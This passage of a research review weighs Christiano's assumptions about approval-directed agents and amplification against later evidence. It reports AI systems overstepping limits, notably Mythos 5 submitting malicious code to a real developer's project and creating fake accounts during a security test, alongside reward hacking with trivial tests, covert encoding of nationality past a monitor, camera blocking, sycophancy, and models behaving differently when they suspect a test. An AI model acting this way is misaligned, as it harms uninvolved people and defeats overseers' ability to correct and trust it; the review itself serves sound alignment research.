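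Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model whose probabilities are off can lower its penalty by correcting them. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid the errors, but it would match its training text much less closely. Kalai and colleagues therefore stressed that hallucination is inevitable only for models that do nothing but match the text.

Christiano was drawn to imitation by the promise that a copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. *Innovation* (2026) describes a theory in which hallucination means breaking almost exactly that promise. In this theory, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something Wikipedia doesn't contain. By this standard a correct new proof would also be a hallucination, just as the useful robot breaks the promise by stacking blocks at its own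 speed.

Christiano's fallback was to maximize a score, and developers do train models further on scores. But the usual tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has an expected score at least as high as saying "I don't know". Nine of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They suggested deducting points for mistakes and stating the rule in the question. If a mistake loses nine points, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 for a model that is 80% sure and 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 for one that is 95% sure, so only the second model should answer.

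Assumption (h) has held up best of the five. Christiano correctly identified how mimicry fails, but this was a much smaller obstacle than he expected, because people and language models share enough abilities for an imperfect copy to be very useful.

### (e) Ability from reward

In another example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3". A person can see at a glance that there is only one, but language models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built from the same pretrained model using reinforcement learning, reliably gets such questions right. It spells the word out and checks each letter in turn, writing out far more steps than a person would need.

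R1 came out in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. To train such a model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since late 2024, this training has again made reinforcement learning a major source of ability, particularly in mathematics and programming. It has also led models to often reason at length before answering, which resembles amplification.

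Whether pretrained models contradicted assumption (e) depends partly on how reinforcement learning is defined. Christiano's proposals relied on a narrow version of the assumption, that a system becomes capable by training on scores for the tasks people want it to do. Pretraining contradicted that version, because a model trained only to predict the next word also learns to translate and write code. The assumption is almost impossible to contradict under Christiano's broad definition of reinforcement learning, which includes prediction, because even GPT-3's ability then came from reward.

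The newer training fits the narrower version much better, but it still depends on pretraining. Suppose a solution is 20 words long and an untrained network picks each word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It would write that solution about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can expect five rewards in 500. (Christiano's ALBA code left a blank for a learner that would combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which is a fair description of how developers now build these models.)

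Reward training on top of a pretrained model also restores some of the gradual growth that ALBA requires. Developers can save copies of the model as it improves, test each one, and stop if they don't like the results. A program that checks the model's answers doesn't have to be more capable than the model, since a short program can verify an answer that took hours of reasoning to find.

But in ALBA the scores express an overseer's judgment, whereas much of the growth in ability in the newer training comes from tasks that need no such judgment. Progress on these tasks can outpace progress on tasks that do need it, and Christiano had described that imbalance as the problem to be solved. Checking that code passes its tests also does not resolve Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" objection, because the check does not confirm that the code does nothing else.

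## Is an agent safe if it can predict what people would object to?

Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Christiano thinks an act-based agent, which chooses each act according to what its user would want next, doesn't need such a list, because of assumption (j). An agent with only the vaguest understanding of people can guess that killing its user is something the user wouldn't approve of, wouldn't do and wouldn't want as a means to anything else, so approval-directed agents, imitation learners and narrow value learners should all avoid it.

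Christiano pictured the possible interpretations of a user's preferences as a landscape, with the right one inside a huge crater of "good enough" interpretations. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them. The user's answers then correct its remaining mistakes, so many imperfect agents end up at the same interpretation. Christiano thought a disaster would happen only if designers got the model of the user badly wrong or made a serious mistake in the framework around it.

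Some invented ratings show why this is plausible. Suppose a user would rate a finished task at 0.9, a quick question at 0.7 and their own death at 0. If each of the agent's predictions is off by up to 0.2, it may ask a question when it should have finished the task, but it will never predict a rating above 0.2 for killing the user. A goal-directed agent has no such margin for error, because if its designers leave one thing out of the goal, the best plan may sacrifice that thing completely.

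The margin protects the user only if large errors don't occur or the agent doesn't search for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ryan Carey each challenged one of these conditions.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that a predictor might sum up a person's behaviour with a rule like "this person takes and approves of whatever maximizes expected utility". The predictor would then have to work out what utility means and how to weigh hypothetical choices, and it could get these details wrong. If killing the user maximized this slightly wrong utility, the agent would conclude that the user approves. Christiano found this unconvincing because the prediction would be objectively bad, and he thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to detect that it is bad, or at least uncertain. The prediction looks comically bad to people, though he granted that this might be partly because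 they are people predicting people.

Language models have largely settled the easy version of this dispute in Christiano's favour. Though not human, they readily predict that people object to being killed, because human writing is full of such objections. Yudkowsky's worry remains more serious for situations nobody has written about, where the predictor may have only a general rule to rely on.

Carey accepted the argument for agents whose acts come from roughly the same distribution as human acts. In that distribution, an act close to a good one is probably good too. But an agent that searches all possible acts for the best one can land on a strange act that scores highly by mistake. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which Carey mentioned as an alternative, makes the contrast exact. It takes the human-like acts that score in, say, the top 1% and picks one of them at random. No act can then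 become more than 100 times as likely as it is for a person. If people do something disastrous once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten million, however wrong its scores are. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring act has no such limit, and a single disastrous act with a mistakenly high score is enough. (The quantilizer's safety has a price, since its typical act is only about as good as the best of 100 human attempts.)

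IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts of this kind. One is that an agent that maximizes approval is still maximizing something and might trick its overseer into giving high ratings. One of Christiano's replies, in IssaRice's summary, is that the agent searches over single actions rather than sequences, so it can't carry out a long deception unless every step looks good by itself. IssaRice notes that this reply seems to depend on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treated even "help me stay in control" as a single act.

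### Today's user and tomorrow's user

Whether approval-direction prevents manipulation also depends on whose opinion the agent uses. Abram Demski explained this in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) by comparing two kinds of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the source of its score instead of doing its job.

In the easy problem, an agent that tries to maximize a reward signal has a reason to tamper with whatever produces it. The solution is to have the agent evaluate plans with its current utility function. The plan "rewrite my utility function to give higher numbers" then scores badly, because it achieves nothing that the current function values. The hard problem arises when the function refers to a person's opinion, because the agent can change that opinion. Approval-direction extends the same solution to this case by having the agent evaluate each plan by the person's current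 standards.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent discovers that it has made an expensive mistake. If it hides the mistake, its user will be happy and rate its work 0.9 at the end of the year. If it confesses, the rating will be 0.6. An agent that maximizes the year-end rating hides the mistake, because the user won't know what it did. An approval-directed agent instead predicts how today's user would rate each plan if they knew about it. The rating might be 0.05 for hiding the mistake and 0.8 for confessing, so this agent confesses.

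An agent that predicts objections is safe only if its model of the user is right. Demski named trusting that model as one of two difficulties that approval-direction introduces, along with competing with systems that plan ahead. An example about bridges shows how the model could go wrong. A system that learns from camera images what bridge-building looks like can meet its goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. A better system applies the concept to its model of the physical world, so it rejects the video because no bridge exists. But because people labelled its training examples, the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits the labels at least as well as "building a bridge". No training example can rule out the first concept, because people would have to label it both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

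The same problem affects an agent that learns approval from ratings, since "whatever Hugh enters as a rating" fits the data at least as well as "what Hugh would approve of". Demski tentatively suggested asking people about made-up cases, including worlds where nobody is present to judge whether a bridge is being built. The system would have to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand to do this, which is close to what informed oversight requires.

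Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* returned to Demski's distinction in March 2026. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's bootstrapping methods would work well, but did not want approval-direction to be rejected along with them. The argument rests on human pride, as in the earlier example of the person who won't trick their idol. Byrnes proposes that the brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when they see themselves as someone their idol would admire. The imagined idol thus helps evaluate the person's plans, just as the present Hugh evaluates an approval-directed agent's plans. If human brains can work this way, approval-direction is compatible with general intelligence in practice as well as in theory.

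Byrnes argued that honest behavior isn't always an attempt to win approval later. Some people stick to their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care most about to despise them for it. The idol can also be a cartoon character, whose real approval nobody can win. Most people are less principled, but if a few sometimes act this way, engineers can study how their brains do it. Byrnes conceded that other motives can outweigh pride.

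Byrnes left both of Demski's difficulties open, and they are still unsolved. An AI system doing valuable work might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned substitute has to judge them in place of the human supervisor. It is unclear what happens when the two disagree. The substitute also can't judge plans that depend on ideas unknown to the supervisor, as in the nanotechnology example.

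A commenter pointed out that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it if it drifts away from what is good. This criticism of the analogy seems right to me, because admirers can persuade themselves that a dead idol would have approved of almost anything. Christiano's counterfactual loop was supposed to prevent such drift by occasionally consulting a real person. Another commenter asked what would happen if an AI system came to care about other AI systems' approval instead of people's.

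### Could a good imitator be dangerous?

Carey's objection doesn't apply to a pure imitation learner, which doesn't search for the highest-scoring act. Cohen and Hutter argued that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it would be unlikely either to take control or to let everyone die if it did.

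Cohen and Hutter restated six opposing arguments in their own words and answered each one. Most of the arguments depend on the assumption that some part of the imitator acquires its own aims.

| Argument | Who raised it | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that chooses takes over the world in order to predict better. | Its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so it has no reason to learn that they affect anything else. |
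| Cartesian demon | Christiano, 2016 | The predictor takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings produce its data, and those beings insert harmful "mistakes". | A hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply. |
| Simplicity of optimality | David Krueger, 2019 | "Achieve X optimally" is simpler than "achieve X as a person would", so the imitator learns the wrong one. | A system clever enough to take over the world can tell human plans from optimal plans. |
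| Character destiny | Gwern Branwen, 2022 | The imitator continues its text as a story about an AI takeover. | Human authors can't write a takeover plan that works, so a copy of one won't either. |
| Rational subroutine | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Copying human planning requires a planner inside the imitator, and the planner pursues its ends. | The planner only produces a plan as part of a prediction, and nothing carries the plan out. |
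| Deceptive alignment | Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | An inner agent imitates people during training so that it survives to pursue its own goal later. | Training would wear the agent away, because it contributes nothing to the imitation. |

Krueger's argument is close to Yudkowsky's objection to act-based agents, so the reply to it also helps Christiano. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over a paper's wording, looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. A model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few would be needlessly complicated.

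The reply about deceptive alignment is weaker. During training, the inner agent can only endorse the imitation or interfere with it, and if it interferes, training changes it. An agent that always endorses has the same effect as a constant "yes", so training should repurpose its part of the network. Cohen and Hutter called this "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. For example, an inner agent might share parameters with the part that imitates people. They also pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues had reinforcement learners in mind rather than imitators.

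This supports (j) well where a system learns only by imitation. But the leading models go through reward training after pretraining, and Cohen and Hutter contrasted imitators with long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning, which they consider a serious extinction risk. Their conclusion also covers only extinction. People lie, steal and break into computers, so a faithful copy of human behaviour will sometimes do the same.

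### Credit for one step at a time

For systems that learn from rewards, *MONA* comes closest to a test of approval-direction. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar target. They compared their method, which gives an action no credit for later rewards, with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same feedback, so they differed only in how they assigned credit.

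In the first environment, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. It gets one reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the whole task, and another for code that passes. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code passes 40% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with both rewards, a total of 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 either way, so it doesn't train the model to write tests that are easier to pass.

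The real results followed this pattern. The model with ordinary training earned high rewards, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less reward and wrote better code.

The second environment asks a model to judge loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrites the application, with a monitor penalizing any mention of nationality, and then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor didn't catch. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it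 wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third environment is a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one block into the hole, and the camera then ends the episode. Each block earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. To use invented step counts, an agent that does this in 10 steps earns 0.90, while one that blocks the camera's view and pushes in both blocks in 30 steps earns 1.70. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one block. But its approval scores came from a strategy already known to be good, so the result mainly shows that the agent still followed good advice when its training was short-sighted. When noise was added to the scores,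 the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a setting that worked without the agent blocking the camera.

The overseer didn't have to recognize any of these tricks. In the programming task, the approval scores by design didn't account for how much the tests covered, and the model still didn't learn to exploit this. That supports Christiano's hope that a rough idea of what people want can be enough if the agent has no incentive to work around it.

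How the overseer forms an opinion matters. In one experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when an unchanging copy of the model made the loan decision. The trained model soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because the hidden information influenced the copy. Asking experts for help can fail in the same way. If an overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer estimate how useful an action will be without seeing its results.

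MONA also limits what a system can learn. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and didn't recommend using it on them. They proposed it for much stronger systems, whose mistakes people might not detect.

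MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could look up the expected answers and write code that prints them. MONA users should therefore make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This is a practical answer to IssaRice's question about what counts as one action. But even a step as small as one reply can mislead the person who reads it.

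### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of the reward that had kept flattery in check.

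This is Demski's hard problem on a small scale. A thumbs-up records how a user feels after reading an answer, so training on it favours answers that make users feel good. Most users would presumably say in advance, if asked, that they don't want an assistant that praises bad business plans. The update made the model better at pleasing people and worse at doing what they would want on reflection, which is the standard Christiano said he had intended.

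Flattery works only if the flatterer can predict what people like to hear, so this was not a failure to understand people. MONA couldn't have prevented it, because the reward comes from the user's reaction to a single reply.

### Predicting an objection and acting anyway

A security test in July 2026 produced more troubling evidence. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and their developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a project the developer maintained and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. The attempt failed, and the institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it caused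 no real-world harm.

In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The model had described its targets as simulated characters. If it had been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access, from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. To the summary of past work that the model relied on in long tasks, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer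 was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section explicitly instructing the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

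So the model could predict the objection, but this made no visible difference to its actions until someone stated the prohibition explicitly. Sometimes it even used its knowledge of people's likely objections to help justify the attack. In 17% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 argued that a genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not it is sound. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence for this explanation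 is indirect.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models compared frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. But the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in three models.

A separate test put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. It measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when they didn't, the main reason they gave.

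| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

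GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it identified practical obstacles, so a more skilled version might attempt it. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't say whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. An agent that holds back because it expects a grader to be watching may behave differently when it doesn't expect one, even if it can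 predict what people would object to.

Christiano could fairly reply that none of these models is an act-based agent. An approval-directed agent predicts its overseer's verdict before every action and acts on that prediction, whereas Mythos 5 answered questions about the attack only when the researchers asked. Judging by the replay, a similar check before every action, blocking any that the model itself described as harmful, would have stopped many of the attacks where the model had plenty of evidence that the maintainer was real.

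The check would have been less reliable in the original incident, where the evidence was weaker. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked on the task, so the check would need a fresh copy of the model or a different model. Even a separate monitor can fail if it trusts the agent's account of the agent's actions. Järviniemi and colleagues cited Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

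Assumption (j) combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about behaviour. Christiano was right that a machine needs very little understanding to predict people's strongest objections, and current models can predict many subtler ones. But this knowledge doesn't by itself make a model behave acceptably. A model trained on reward can learn to flatter the people whose reactions it predicts, or to complete a task despite an objection that it can state correctly. The evidence contradicts (j) for models trained in the usual way, but doesn't settle whether (j) holds for an agent that chooses every action by its overseer's predicted judgment. MONA's results are encouraging, but they come from small environments where the researchers knew what the cheating would look like.

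## Has step-by-step bootstrapping worked in practice?

Assumption (k) is that an agent becomes more capable when given extra time to think, and that developers can train a fast agent to have the same ability. ALBA also requires every round to preserve alignment. Gains in ability don't guarantee this, because the loop could produce increasingly capable agents that serve their users less and less well. Most experiments so far have measured only ability.

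### Search as the amplifier

The clearest success was in Go. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that started from random play and learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described it as becoming its own teacher, with each round of training improving its play slightly.

The mechanism is close to ALBA's. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a single neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for every move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play into the future. At every position *s* on the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

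Q(*s*, *a*) + U(*s*, *a*), where U(*s*, *a*) is proportional to P(*s*, *a*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore favours moves that have worked well and high-probability moves it has rarely tried.

Training then adjusts the network's probabilities towards the results of the search. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%, but out of 1,600 tries, the search tries the first 400 times and the second 1,000 times. At the simplest setting, the new targets are the moves' shares of those tries, 25% and 62.5%. After enough such corrections, the network gives the second move a higher probability even before searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

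After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Search made the program much stronger. The network reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played whichever move it gave the highest probability. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

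Training had also put a lot of ability back into the fast agent, the network. On its own, the network had a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which needed search to play that well.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, dated 19 October 2017, Christiano pointed out that AlphaGo Zero resembles his own scheme. The network is the fast agent, the search is amplification, and training the network on the search's results is distillation. He didn't think this kind of search would preserve alignment if it were used to pursue a simple goal in the real world, but he thought letting an agent "think longer" might, provided the agent started out close enough to aligned.

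Every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the network's estimates can't drift far from reality. ALBA, however, has no such check, as a participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out. Another participant, apparently Christiano, agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than amplification in general, and said this had partly motivated a later experiment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, added that people often measure a Go program on a single axis, without separating alignment from capability. People only want the program to play well, so its success can't show how the loop affects an agent's alignment.

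### The loop without an outside score

The later experiment tested whether the loop could teach a model anything without a winner to learn from. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a model X to answer questions with the help of an expert H. The expert splits a question into subquestions, X answers those, and the expert combines the answers. Four processes run at the same time:

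1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the program records each of H's decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ answers many more questions with X's help, which saves the expert's time.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers in a single step.

The expert was a short program rather than a person, and the five tasks were small puzzles with definite answers.

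| Task | How the expert splits a question | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Say where an item ends up after repeating the same shuffle up to 63 times | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined through other variables | Look up the definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
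| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

For example, to find where an item ends up after twelve shuffles, the expert asks X where it is after six, and then where an item in that place is after six more. At first X answers at random, but the expert can work out two or three shuffles alone, so X learns those. With X's help, the expert can then handle four to seven, X learns those too, and the range keeps roughly doubling.

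X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Training X took only thousands of decisions by the expert, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Some error built up because the amplified system needed several of X's answers to be right at once, which made it slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. For stability, the amplified system consulted an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one, much as Christiano had earlier suggested consulting an older agent.

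So the loop can add ability without an outside score, at least when someone supplies a correct way to split up the problem. Christiano and colleagues said their results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. X also learned by copying the amplified system's answers, while ALBA's agents learn from an overseer's scores.

The experiment didn't test alignment either. Each question had one right answer, so the results couldn't have distinguished a capable agent with the wrong aims from one with the right aims. X also doesn't have to follow the expert's steps. It may learn an efficient shortcut that treats the whole problem at once, so knowing that the expert's steps were sensible isn't enough to infer what X is doing.

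### Splitting real problems

Ought studied the human part of the question, without machine learning. In one trial (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

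The trial produced 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought then chose how to combine the judgments so that the system accepted as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. The resulting system classified 55% of claims correctly from the claim alone, 65% with one layer of evidence and 69% with two. The two-layer version accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones.

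These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought fitted the settings after seeing the data. With other reasonable settings, the two-layer accuracy fell to 59% or 55%, and Ought called the method brittle. Ought also couldn't tell from the data whether two layers were really better than one.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The clues to their age were scattered across the review, and no short quotation contained them. In eight of the nine false acceptances that Ought examined, judges had missed that part of the claim was unsupported. The overseer in the invented bus example for ALBA needed the same skill to notice that an answer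 left out the purchase price.

A year later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) combined splitting with a large language model. Christiano helped manage the project at OpenAI. A fixed procedure cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. If each step reduces the text to an eighth of its length, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 12,500 words, then about 1,560, then about 195.

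People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing the ones it wrote. They only had to judge each summary against the text it summarized, which could itself be a set of summaries. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's summaries and the models'. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 in just over 5% of cases and 5 out of 7 in just over 15%. On average they were much worse than the human summaries, and they often read like a list of events. Ratings for whole books were well below ratings for any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

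Some errors came from splitting the text into sections. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, meaning a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A theme that builds through hundreds of small details can also disappear if each detail is too minor for a section summary.

More training at the upper levels didn't help. A model trained on only the first part of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues also didn't distill whole-book summarizing into one step, which would have required a model that could take in a whole book. The project therefore supports the idea that models can help people supervise work too long for them to check, but it tests only half of assumption (k).

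### Models that learn from their own judgments

Anthropic built the first well-known system to run both halves on open-ended conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without having people label any answers as harmful. They wrote 16 principles, the "constitution", and had models apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers ask it to criticize its answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it, repeating this up to four times. They then train a pretrained model to produce the rewritten answers directly. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on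 about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness, then train the assistant to score highly on it.

People who talked to the final assistants found them less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The comparison partly favoured the new method, because the raters were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. The method is a recognizable form of amplification and distillation, in which a model takes several steps to improve an answer and training then teaches a model to give the improved answer in one step.

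The models' criticisms of their own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about equally well when they skipped the criticism and simply rewrote the answer, so careful thought may explain less of the gain than the design suggests. Step-by-step reasoning did help models choose between two answers. But training for too long on those choices produced assistants that were overly harsh or told almost anyone who asked about a sensitive subject that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

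Reasoning models go through a similar cycle many more times, with the long series of steps they write out acting as the amplifier. They mainly learn to reason better, and often at greater length, rather than to skip the slow process as AlphaGo Zero's network did. Developers also train smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones. Using the ability then takes less compute, but the smaller model still reasons step by step.

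When no program can check the answers, developers increasingly have a model grade them, often with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer needs. In Ye and Benton's experiments, written guidelines alone recovered about a third of the possible gain. Others let the model being trained provide its own reward. *RLSR* (2025), which studies this approach, cites the 2018 amplification experiment.

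A model can learn from its own grades, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems, and as a grader it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are right. If the model learns to produce answers like the accepted ones, its success rate rises from 30% to 66%. A second round with an equally good grader raises it to 90%.

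The second round works only if the grader's mistakes are random. If the grader instead always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer and rejects all the others, the first round gives the same 66%, but all the remaining wrong answers are of the kind it accepts. The second round then lowers the success rate slightly, to about 63%, and it keeps falling because the grader can't filter out the remaining errors and each further round makes them more common.

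DeepSeek faced this problem in 2025 when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. It first trained a checker on proofs that experts had graded, then used the checker's scores to train a proof writer. Another model examined the checker's criticisms, because a checker can give the right grade for invented reasons. As the writer improved and its proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the checker many times on each proof and trained it on the combined verdicts. In the last rounds, this replaced human grading. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is about as close as any published system has come to ALBA's alternation between a slow judge and a fast learner, although experts rarely disagree about what counts as a correct answer in mathematics.

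### How far can such a loop go?

Byrnes defended approval-directed agents in 2026 but doubted that amplification would achieve much. In a footnote to *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes predicted that systems built by amplification would never be powerful enough to play an important part in the danger from superintelligent AI or in solving it. At most, they would be part of the background, like search engines.

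*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a separate post by Byrnes, gives part of the reasoning. People who spend years on a new subject come to think in ways they couldn't have at the start. A model that only imitates people would have to predict the result of all that learning without doing the learning itself. Byrnes thinks such a model can't come close to representing the right prediction, however much text it can process at once.

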